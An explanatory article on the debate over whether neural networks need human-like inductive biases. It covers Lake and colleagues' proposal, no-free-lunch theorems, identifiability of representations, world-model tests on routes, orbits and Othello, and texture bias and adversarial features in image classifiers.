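# Pattern-recognition deep learning and human-like learning: do statistical learners need human-meaningful structure?

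## Two ways a machine can learn, and what the dispute is about

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which researchers train large networks of simple, neuron-like units on data. In the 2010s it became the leading method for recognizing images and speech and for playing games, and researchers have since used it to build the large language models behind today's chatbots. Throughout this period, cognitive scientists, who study how people perceive, learn and reason, have debated whether such networks learn the way people do, and what a machine loses if it doesn't.

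Much of the argument centers on a long article by Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed in 2017 with 27 commentaries. The article contrasts two approaches to intelligence. Pattern recognition treats prediction as primary. The learner sees many examples and finds features shared by those with the same label or the same value in a game. In model building, the primary task is to form a causal model of the world. The learner works out what produces the things it observes, then uses that model to explain them, imagine what could have happened instead, and plan.

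The two kinds of learner differ in how they judge whether a tower of wooden blocks will fall. A model builder estimates the blocks' positions, weights and friction, then simulates what happens next, much as a video game's physics engine does. It can use the same simulation to predict what happens if someone jolts the table, glues two blocks together or swaps the wood for styrofoam. A pattern recognizer learns the answer from labelled pictures. Lake and colleagues describe one such system, PhysNet, which researchers at Facebook trained in 2016 on between 100,000 and 200,000 scenes. It matched people on simple real photographs and beat them on synthetic images, but it had learned only one judgment, for towers of two to four cubes. Much larger networks have followed, but the dispute is still about the difference in kind between a predictor trained to answer one question and a model that can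 also answer new ones.

The distinction between pattern recognition and model building is separate from the distinction between neural networks and other methods. Lake and colleagues point out that some neural network research in the 1980s was closer to model building than the image classifiers in use when they wrote. They also note that fast pattern recognition can replace the slow steps of reasoning with a model.

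### How a network learns

Each unit in a network multiplies each signal it receives by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes a result on to the next layer. Training sets the weights. Suppose a network has a single weight *w* that multiplies its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, which is negative, so a larger *w* would lower the error. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a small step size from *w*. With a step size of 0.05, *w* becomes 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the squared error drops to 5.76. After enough repetitions, *w* settles at 3.

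Large networks do this with millions or billions of weights at once, using an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate the slope for each one. The error measures wrong labels in an image classifier, and in a language model it measures how badly the network predicted the next word or piece of a word. The procedure changes the weights to reduce this error, and nothing in it refers to objects, causes or goals.

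The ultimate goal is generalization, meaning good performance on cases that were not in the training data. New cases may closely resemble the training cases or differ from them systematically, for example by combining familiar words in an unfamiliar way. Most of the dispute between cognitive scientists and engineers is about cases that differ systematically.

Generalization depends on the network's representations, the internal numbers it uses to encode an input. In networks that learn to classify objects, early layers tend to respond to edges and later ones to textures, then parts, then whole objects. If two pictures produce similar numbers, the network tends to treat them alike, whether or not a person would. Representational alignment is the degree to which a person and a network judge the same things to be similar.

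The one-weight network also has an inductive bias, which every learner needs. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well. A single example, 2 in and 6 out, fits both "multiply by 3" and "add 4". Given a 5, this network will answer 15 because it can only multiply, while a network that could only add would answer 9. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. Told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid, one learner guesses, using the number line, that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid. Another guesses "3,4 -> 3" because it favors strings that share characters with the original. A theorist can express such a preference as a prior, which assigns probabilities to the hypotheses before any data come in.

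So every learner has biases. Image networks, for example, have long applied the same small filter at every position in a picture, which amounts to assuming that a cat is the same sort of thing wherever it appears. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, observed that deep learning already exploits several such biases and asked which human ones to add. The biases of large networks are hard to specify. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) describes them as soft constraints from a variety of sources, more like a prior that favors some hypotheses than a rule that forbids the rest. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), researchers still have no precise way to compare the biases of two network designs except to train both and test them.

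### What Lake and colleagues ask for

The dispute is over which biases a machine needs and where it should get them. Lake and colleagues answer with a list of ingredients, starting with two abilities that infants show early.

Infants have an intuitive physics. At two months, perhaps sooner, they expect objects to persist, to move along continuous paths, to hold together and not to pass through one another. By about six months they have separate expectations for liquids, which can get through barriers that stop a solid. Infants also have an intuitive psychology, expecting agents to have goals and to pursue them efficiently. Developmental psychologists call these expectations, together with early ones about number and space, core knowledge.

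Representing beliefs and goals can help a machine interpret actions that look the same. Suppose agent A heads for a box and agent B steps in the way. A rule about movement could label B a nuisance. But if the box holds something harmful and A doesn't know it, B is protecting A, and if A knows and wants it anyway, B is being paternalistic. A learner that relies on visible cues needs another exception for each variation, whereas one that represents beliefs and goals can handle all of them with the same model. Lake and colleagues concede that a network might approximate an infant's judgments from a tremendous number of examples without any concept of a goal, but they doubt that it would cope when the setting changed.

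The remaining ingredients concern learning itself:

- Causal models represent the process that produced an observation. A handwritten letter, on this view, is a sequence of pen strokes. A network can generate convincing digits by steps that look nothing like writing, and Lake and colleagues would not count that as a causal model.
- Compositionality is the ability to understand or produce new combinations of known parts. Someone who sees an unfamiliar scooter can take it apart mentally into wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars, and put the parts together differently.
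- Learning to learn means that earlier tasks speed up later ones. Machine learning has two common versions. Pretraining exposes a network to broad data before it gets a particular task, and meta-learning trains it on many small learning problems so that it improves at learning new ones.

They add that people do all this quickly, and look to neural networks for help with the speed.

Lake and colleagues call their discussion "agnostic with regards to the origins of the key ingredients". Infants may be born with intuitive physics or learn it in their first weeks, and an engineer may write it into a program or a network may acquire it in training. They claim that the ingredients must be present and active by the time the learner meets a new task. The article does not argue that knowledge must be hand-coded or innate.

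### Who supplies the structure

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, accepted the list but objected to the agnosticism. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) agreed that humanlike intelligence depends on rich internal models and prior knowledge. They wanted agents to build those models for themselves, with as little hand-engineering as possible. They noted that models of physics and psychology are unusually easy to engineer by hand, because mature sciences already describe those domains. Models of Japanese cuisine or ice skating would be harder to write.

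Lake and two co-authors had built a program that learned new handwritten characters from one example, using pen strokes they had given it as basic parts. Lake and colleagues had complained that a rival neural network needed extensive pretraining before it could do anything comparable. In their sharpest point, Botvinick and colleagues replied that the program also depended on pretraining, namely its designers' lifetime of experience with writing. That seems right, and it means the two approaches can't be compared simply by counting the examples each needs. They may still differ in the effort they take, because an engineer can write down a useful assumption once and reuse it, provided that somebody knows the assumption and it holds in the domain.

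The DeepMind group also accepted some built-in structure, but only generic assumptions, such as the position-blind filters of image networks or a general format for objects and relations, and left the specifics to learning. Their disagreement with Lake and colleagues is therefore modest and concerns how detailed the built-in structure should be. In another commentary, *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues went further. They rejected built-in compositional representations altogether, arguing that these make a learner less responsive to context, and expected an adult's "start-up software" to come from general-purpose learning on many related tasks. The computer scientist Richard Sutton later made a broader case against building in human knowledge.

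An earlier version of this dispute was about compositionality. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, so a mind that can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs. They argued that there was no reason to expect this of the neural networks of the time, and concluded that a network could at most be the hardware on which a symbol-manipulating mind runs.

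Developments since 2017 have partly favored the statistical learners. Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, now hold that pretrained networks can have quite different biases from networks trained from scratch, including biases toward composition and toward learning from a few examples, which researchers had assumed to require explicit symbols. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) disputes that networks have human-like systematic compositionality even now. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports implicit symbolic structure in a wide range of models, which the networks implement only approximately. Griffiths and colleagues also stress that the networks with these biases were trained on language, computer code and mathematics, which are all symbolic systems. People had therefore already put structure into the data, even though nobody coded it into the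 networks by hand.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"Machines need human-like structure" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one of them may be worthless for another.

The capability claim says that machines cannot reach human-level generalization without human-like inductive biases. Lake and colleagues come close to making this claim when they suggest that gradient descent in a fixed network might never build the right representations from scratch, however much data it had. They hedge this and limit their article to AI inspired by human thought, calling other approaches perfectly reasonable. Failures that persist as data and computing power grow would support the claim, especially failures on systematically new cases. A single system that lacked such biases and still generalized as well as people would refute the claim, but it is hard to tell whether a system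 lacks them. A language model that reasons well refutes the idea that engineers must install human-like biases, but it may have absorbed those biases from human text, in which case it would not refute the capability claim.

The data-efficiency claim is that machines need such biases to learn from as little experience as people do. This claim is the more modest one and has the clearest evidence. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner experiences roughly 10 million to 100 million words of language, while a large language model is trained on trillions, and they report that models trained on human-sized amounts are much less impressive. Similarly, people pick up video games in minutes that an early game-playing network needed hundreds of hours to learn. A network with only generic biases that learned as well as a child from a child's experience would count against the claim. Scaling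 laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's error to computing power, data or size, can help test the claim by showing how much data a given bias saves.

Much of the disagreement over data efficiency is about what counts as experience. A person who sits down to a new game brings years of other games and ordinary life, as well as a long evolutionary history. Lake and colleagues grant this and say their point is that people never start from scratch. That is fair, but a test then has to state which earlier learning it counts for each side, including pretraining and the engineer's knowledge.

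The communication claim is that people can reliably instruct and check a machine only if it shares their concepts. High scores on a task are not evidence for or against this. Capable systems would support the claim if they misread instructions in ways traceable to foreign concepts, or if experts could not follow their decisions. The claim would be false if people could reliably instruct and check a system whose concepts stayed foreign to them.

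Chess shows that the capability claim can be false even if the communication claim is true. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. It did have the rules and a search procedure that used them to look ahead, so it planned with an exact model of the game. But it started with no human chess concepts and didn't need any to win. At least in chess, then, a machine can match human ability without sharing human biases.

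Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for concepts that human games did not contain. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and continue on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to regroup on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps the advantage. The researchers turned such concepts into puzzles for four top grandmasters, who found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions than before. So people can sometimes learn a machine's concepts, and a strict version of the communication claim, that they never can, looks wrong. But this took a purpose-built extraction method and some of the best players alive, and the researchers had kept only those concepts that a second AI system could learn.

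## Why data alone do not fix what is learned

In the example of 2 in and 6 out, the learner could multiply by 3 or add 4. More examples narrow such choices, but the learner still needs an inductive bias to determine its outputs for any cases outside the training data. Mathematicians have proved several versions of this claim, each with assumptions that limit how far it applies to real learners.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

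Three yes-or-no features can describe eight different objects. If a hidden rule labels each object 0 or 1 and a learner sees five of the labels, eight rules fit what it has seen, because each of the three missing labels could be 0 or 1. Whatever the learner guesses for those three, one of the eight rules makes all three guesses right, three rules make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right. If the eight rules are equally likely, the learner gets 1.5 out of 3 right on average, the same as a learner that flips a coin or one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern it saw.

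In 1996, the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved a general version, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a simple form of it. Suppose there are *k* possible labels and all target functions, meaning all the rules that could assign the right answers, are equally likely. Then every algorithm has an expected error rate of (*k* − 1)/*k* on inputs it has not seen, however many training examples it gets. That is 50 percent with two labels and 90 percent with ten. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts a related result from 1980, when Tom Mitchell, an early machine learning researcher, proved that a learner with no bias cannot do better than memorize.

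The no-free-lunch result depends mainly on the assumption that all target functions are equally likely. Under this assumption, the labels a learner has seen give it no information about the others. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor* gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years but is just as likely to be green tomorrow. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible objects, so a rule is a list of 1,048,576 yes-or-no labels. Computer programs shorter than 1,000 bits can produce fewer than 2^1,000 of the 2^1,048,576 possible lists. Nearly all the rest look like coin tosses, so a rule drawn uniformly from all the lists almost certainly would too. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning is impossible in such a world and becomes possible only if we exclude these artificial cases.

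Wolpert has defended the assumption of a uniform prior. As *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) describes the debate, he grants that the real world may well be non-uniform but argues that this gives no reason to prefer any particular algorithm, because as many priors favor algorithm A over B as favor B over A. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz replies that anyone who adopts the uniform prior is already certain that the world is irregular. Wolpert is right that the existence of patterns in the world doesn't show that a given algorithm will find them. But his theorem gives no reason to expect algorithms to perform equally well on the problems people actually have.

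Another version of the theorem shows that every learner fails at some task, without assuming anything about which rules are likely in the world. The proof in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) picks a rule at random, but only as a step in the argument. A learner that has seen at most half the inputs will get half of the others wrong on average, so its average error over all inputs is at least a quarter. There must therefore be at least one rule on which its error is at least a quarter. The theorem does not show how often such rules occur in practice.

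According to Wolpert's later article, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), how well a learner generalizes depends on how closely the weights it gives to possible target functions line up with how probable those functions are in the real world, given the training data. A good bias is therefore one that suits the world the learner is in.

### Four numbers and the rules that fit them

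The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, a co-author of Lake and colleagues' article, devised a game in the late 1990s that makes the choice among rules easy to calculate. Someone thinks of a rule that picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 100, then draws four of those numbers at random: 16, 8, 2 and 64. Most people who see these examples conclude that 4 and 32 also fit the rule, and not much else does. They reject "even numbers", even though it fits all four examples.

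Bayes' rule multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by its likelihood, the probability of drawing these examples if the hypothesis is true. If a hypothesis picks out *h* numbers, each has a 1/*h* chance of being drawn each time, so four draws have a likelihood of (1/*h*)^4.

| Hypothesis | Members | Likelihood | Compared with "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | about 4,800 times lower |
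| Powers of two from 2 to 64 | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | equal |
| Those powers except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 | about 2 times higher |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 1 in 256 | about 5 times higher |

The likelihood counts strongly against "even numbers", since drawing four powers of two from fifty even numbers would be a remarkable coincidence. But by the same calculation, "powers of two except 32" has a higher likelihood than "powers of two", and a bare list of the four examples has a higher likelihood than both. On likelihood alone, the best hypothesis is therefore memorization, and only the prior rules out the exception for 32.

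Suppose a learner initially treats "powers of two" as 1,000 times more probable than "powers of two except 32". After the four examples, the first rule is still about 480 times more probable. More data can reverse this, because each draw that isn't 32 multiplies the odds for the second rule by 1.2. If 32 never appears, the second rule becomes more probable after 38 draws in total, but a single 32 rules it out. A prior of this kind therefore matters most when there are few data.

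The likelihood also depends on the assumption that someone drew the examples from the numbers that fit. If the person had instead picked numbers from 1 to 100 at random and said whether each one fit, every rule consistent with the answers would have the same likelihood, and the 4,800 to 1 advantage over "even numbers" would disappear. People who treat the examples as a helpful sample are using a belief about where the data came from.

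### Why unlabeled data cannot pick out the factors

Suppose a learner sees thousands of unlabeled pictures of discs that vary in size and brightness, and it has to encode each picture with two numbers. A person would want one number for size and the other for brightness. Researchers call such properties "factors of variation" and call a representation "disentangled" if each of its numbers tracks one factor.

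Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that unlabeled data cannot identify such factors without further assumptions. Suppose the discs' size and brightness vary independently, each following the same bell curve around an average of zero. Plotted on a graph, the discs form a round cloud, which looks the same after a turn of 45 degrees. The turned axes measure (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2, so one runs from small and dark to large and bright and the other from small and bright to large and dark. These two quantities are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A learner that uses them can reproduce exactly the same collection of pictures, so no number of extra pictures can distinguish it from a learner that uses size and brightness.

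The theorem extends this to other distributions. Any two or more independent factors with a joint probability density can be remixed in infinitely many ways that make every new number depend on every old one but leave the overall distribution unchanged. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no dependable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. More disentangled models also didn't seem to need fewer examples for later tasks, which counts against the expectation that human-looking factors automatically reduce the data needed.

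Later work on identifiability, which asks whether unlimited data would settle the answer, has shown what extra information is enough. Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) proved that a model can recover the factors, apart from their order and scale, if each observation comes with a second variable, such as a time or a category, that shifts the factors' distributions in sufficiently varied ways. Locatello and colleagues (2020) used pairs of pictures that share some factors, as neighboring video frames often do. If only the brightness of a disc changes, a learner with the original axes changes one number, while a learner with the rotated axes changes both. A preference for changing few numbers at a time therefore favors the original axes, size and brightness. This preference amounts to an assumption about how scenes change, and it doesn't require a person to name the factors.

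### The preferences that networks already have

Neural networks can represent an enormous range of functions, yet they still generalize, partly because the training procedure tends to produce some functions rather than others in ways the error function does not specify.

Suppose a network has two weights, multiplies each of its two inputs by the matching weight, and adds the results. It is trained on one example, with inputs 1 and 2 and the answer 5. Weights of 1 and 2 fit this exactly, as do 3 and 1, or 5 and 0. Gradient descent can change the weights only in proportion to the inputs. If both weights start at zero, it therefore ends at 1 and 2, which have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that fit. If they start at 4 and 0, it ends at 4.2 and 0.4. Both trained networks fit the example exactly, but for the new inputs 1 and 0, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 4.2.

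Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the general pattern a soft inductive bias, in this case a preference for simpler functions among those that fit the data equally well. For instance, a curve-fitting program might allow a curve with fifteen bends but penalize each one, so that it draws a straight line through points on a line and adds bends only when a straight line fits poorly. Wilson argues that this bias accounts for several supposed puzzles about deep learning, including the success of networks with more weights than training examples, and that long-standing theory already covers them.

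One result from that theory uses a code, fixed before training, that describes every possible function in some number of bits. With 99 percent confidence, a function's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on *n* training cases by no more than √((*L* ln 2 + ln 100)/(2*n*)), where *L* is the length of its description in bits. Given 100,000 training cases, a function that takes 1,000 bits to describe will do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new cases. If it takes 100,000 bits, the limit is 59 points, which is useless. The number of weights does not matter, provided that the trained network has a short description. But the guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the training data, not the systematically different cases that most concern Lake and colleagues.

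The bound also leaves open which code to use, and a function that is short in one code can be long in another. What counts as simple for a network depends on its design. Image networks, for example, often learn texture more easily than shape. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* shows how sensitive these preferences are to design. Each unit in a network passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a curve called an activation function. Damien Teney and colleagues replaced the standard curves with ones tuned to particular kinds of text, then trained new models from scratch. Only 128 numbers carried over from the tuning. The tuned designs beat the standard ones on all seven datasets, which covered ordinary English, computer code and mathematics. Curves tuned for English worked well for code, but most of those tuned for mathematics did worse than the standard curves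 on both English and code. Curves tuned on text in scrambled order worked very poorly, so the tuning had picked up more than word frequencies. The researchers trained over 6,000 models, but all were small, and it remains open whether the gains would hold in large ones.

### Streets and planets

These preferences can let a network predict well without learning the structure that produced its data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan. The network trained on shortest routes almost always chose a legal next turn, and it found the shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of start and destination. When the researchers forced random detours with a 1 percent chance at each turn, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. With a 10 percent chance, it fell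 to 8 percent. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same onward trips, but the network often treated them differently.

A network trained on random wanderings was far less fragile, and nearly all its routes were still valid at the 10 percent detour rate. It had more training data than the others, but quantity alone doesn't explain the difference, because a network of the same size trained on 31 million imperfect shortest routes was as fragile as the first. Varied data can determine parts of what a network learns that would otherwise depend on its bias. Even so, the network trained on random wanderings failed half the time to treat routes to the same place alike.

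In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) extended the question to physics. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them well. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law that explains them.

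Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to predict each next position. The network had 109 million weights and explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in positions in new systems. To see what else it had learned, the researchers made 100 small datasets whose answers depended only on masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which are quantities in Newton's theory. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of the network on each dataset. If the network had organized its knowledge around those quantities, the copies should have treated physically similar situations alike. But they often treated them differently, and they gave similar answers for very different situations.

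The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force and used a program that searches for a short formula to match its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program returned five formulas, all nonsense. One made the force depend on a single body's mass and ignored distance. When the program was run on the predictions of a simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time. The nonsense formulas are best taken as a sign that the network's predictions followed no simple law, since the program could use sines and cosines and would use them to fit noise. In a smaller test, the researchers gave three commercial language models of 2025, since replaced by newer ones, the coordinates of orbits and 10 of 450 force values, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor.

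Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code with random starting values, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and its internal codes for a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clumps. Liu and colleagues instead fed in plain coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

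This improved the predictions but did not by itself produce Newton's law. When the network received the past 100 positions, its internal numbers encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it received only the last two, they encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions give the planet's location and velocity, so the network only has to work out how gravity bends the path, whereas a hundred are enough to draw the ellipse and continue it. The network given 100 positions also predicted better, so training that rewarded only prediction favored fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, over calculating the force. Every orbit circled a sun of the same mass, so the experiment could not test whether the network had learned how force depends on the sun's mass.

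Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise a second objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, that testing a network by fine-tuning it can erase the knowledge the test is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and fitted only a weighted sum of its internal numbers to the force. On 50 unfamiliar test sets, this sum correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have knowledge it lacks. On a simulated supernova that their networks had failed to learn, it produced a correlation of 0.71, while the unchanged networks showed almost none.

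This is good evidence that the orbit network encoded more physics than its fine-tuned copies showed, but it does not overturn the original finding. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered has an inverse-square term, but also an extra term involving distance and mass, so it is not exactly Newton's law. They also attribute some of the damage to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That applies to the test on our own solar system, but the nonsense formulas came from a test with 9,000 training systems and stars of varied mass. People also adapt networks by fine-tuning in practice. If a network encodes force but does not use it when learning a related task, it still lacks a bias toward Newton's law.

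Studies of the board game Othello disagree in a similar way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the whole board from its internal numbers, and when they edited that internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited version. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks still generalize poorly from the board when they learn new tasks. A network fine-tuned to report the board often got squares wrong but still gave a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had learned the distinctions it needed for predicting legal moves better than it had learned others.

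Part of this dispute is about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses the term for any internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state, and the Othello network has one by that definition. Vafa and colleagues also require the network to generalize according to that representation. Their test is stricter and closer to what Lake and colleagues want from a causal model, but it misses some of what networks learn from prediction. Training on legal moves raised their transformer's accuracy at judging which side had more pieces from 75 to 96 percent, but did not improve its scores on the test.

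### From some bias to a human bias

Learning requires some bias, and people have biases that serve them well, but it does not follow that machines need the same ones. The no-free-lunch theorem applies equally to people and machines. In Wolpert's later account, a learner's success depends on how well it fits the world, and a learner could achieve that fit with biases no person has.

In several of the cases above, the structure does not seem to match how people ordinarily think. Nobody thinks in terms of the curves that Teney and colleagues tuned, but the curves helped. The Othello network encodes squares most plainly as "mine" and "yours", which switch with each turn, whereas a person would describe them as black and white. Liu and colleagues got a network to learn Newton's force by limiting its view of the past to two positions. They chose two because they knew Newton's theory, so they did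 use human knowledge, but it came from physics rather than from the expectations of infants. A network can also acquire useful biases through earlier training, and these need not be human either.

An argument for human biases needs another premise, which could be that people determine the right answer. In the number game, the correct rule is whatever the other person has in mind, so a learner with a different sense of which rules are natural will get it wrong however well it reasons. The same is true of the disc pictures if the task is to sort them as a customer would. But what people find natural does not determine the right answer about orbits.

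The other possibility is that human biases fit a domain better than the alternatives an engineer could supply. This is plausible for a tower of blocks, since solid objects persist and block one another, and a learner given an infant's expectations doesn't need to rediscover this. Researchers have to show it separately for each domain by comparing a learner that has the human bias with one that has a different bias, both trained on the same data.

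## Image recognition: predictive features that people do not use

A network can often learn object categories from cues that people ignore or cannot see, even though people invented the categories and human biases would seem to help in learning them. Much of the evidence comes from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats, labeled +1, from dogs, labeled −1, using two features that also take the values +1 and −1. One responds to pointed ears and matches the label in 90 percent of the training photographs. The other responds to a faint pixel pattern that no person would notice and matches the label in 95 percent. The average product of feature and label is then 0.8 for the ears (0.9 − 0.1) and 0.9 for the pattern (0.95 − 0.05). In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*,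 Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) describe a simple model of training in which each feature's weight grows in proportion to this average. The pattern therefore gets more weight than the ears, even though people can see only the ears.

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that works on its training data but fails in other conditions. ImageNet gives networks many opportunities to do this. One network could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show a whole animal, and could not tell how the patches fitted together. Its top five guesses still included the correct category for 70 percent of the pictures, compared with 93 percent for ResNet-50, a widely used network without these restrictions.

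### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether shape or texture determines how an image is classified when the two conflict. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) apply the same filters at every position in an image. The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 everyday categories. They used only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

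The researchers put elephant skin on a cat with a style-transfer program, which adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the numbers an image network computes from it meet two targets. The numbers at each position should resemble those for the cat photograph, which preserves the outline. The statistics of how features occur together, regardless of position, should resemble those for the elephant skin. The researchers made five pictures for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total, and left out the 80 in which the two categories were the same.

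Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers also translated the networks' answers into the 16 categories. They then calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. If a network classifies 132 of the 1,200 pictures by shape, 468 by texture and 600 as something else, its shape bias is 132/(132 + 468), or 22 percent.

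People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent. ResNet-50 scored 22.1 percent, and the other three networks scored between 17 and 43 percent. Another group of people still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore the shape and name the texture.

Geirhos and colleagues then gave every photograph in ImageNet the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81 percent. The network's design had not changed, so the earlier low score must have come largely from the training data.

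### Labels that look wrong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the alterations changed real, predictive features, though many researchers had regarded such failures as aberrations. They devised an experiment to check their suspicion.

The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they picked a target category and altered the pixels slightly until a trained network assigned the picture to that category. The network might then classify a photograph of a dog as a cat, although a person would still see a dog. The researchers labeled this photograph "cat" and put it in a new training set, in which nearly every label looked wrong to people. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested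 it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3 percent of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original data and 10 percent for guessing. In a second version, every category had a fixed target, so all dogs, for example, were assigned the target "cat", and accuracy was 43.7 percent.

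The lower figure is more convincing. With random targets, some visible information about the target might have leaked into the pictures, and Gabriel Goh's follow-up analysis found a small effect of this kind. With fixed targets, the visible features pointed to the wrong answer, so a network that had learned to call dog-shaped things cats would have done worse than guessing on ordinary photographs. The new network did much better than guessing, so it must have learned from the alterations. These could help only if similar patterns occur in ordinary photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues therefore concluded that the patterns are regularities in the data.

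They also ran the experiment in the opposite direction, building a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist such alterations. Ordinary training on this set produced a network that was fairly resistant. Shared features would also explain why an alteration designed to fool one network often fools another trained separately.

### Larger networks and better tests

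The networks in these experiments are now old, and later ones have scored higher on the cue-conflict test. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reported a higher shape bias in vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly, though a ResNet's overall pattern of mistakes was closer to people's. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), a transformer with 22 billion weights reached a shape bias of 87 percent. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested language models that accept images, which newer models have since replaced. When asked to choose a category, these models had shape biases of about 53 to 74 percent, and changing the prompt could lower the figure to 49 percent or raise it to 72 percent.

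A network can have a higher shape bias without being better at recognizing shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gets 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80 and 20 percent right. In practice, some of the networks in *FlexiViT* (2022) had a higher shape bias than others mainly because they were worse at recognizing textures.

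The list of permitted answers also affects the result. According to Kim and colleagues, convolutional networks choosing among all their labels named the shape in 4 percent of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21 percent, on average. When the choice was limited to the test's own categories, they named the shape in 20 percent and the texture in 30 percent. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias, or the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, is 16 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second. People also had trouble with the pictures and often disagreed about which texture they showed.

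Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object that the "texture" in the original pictures included colors and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well, which gave it more space than the shape. They add that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape.

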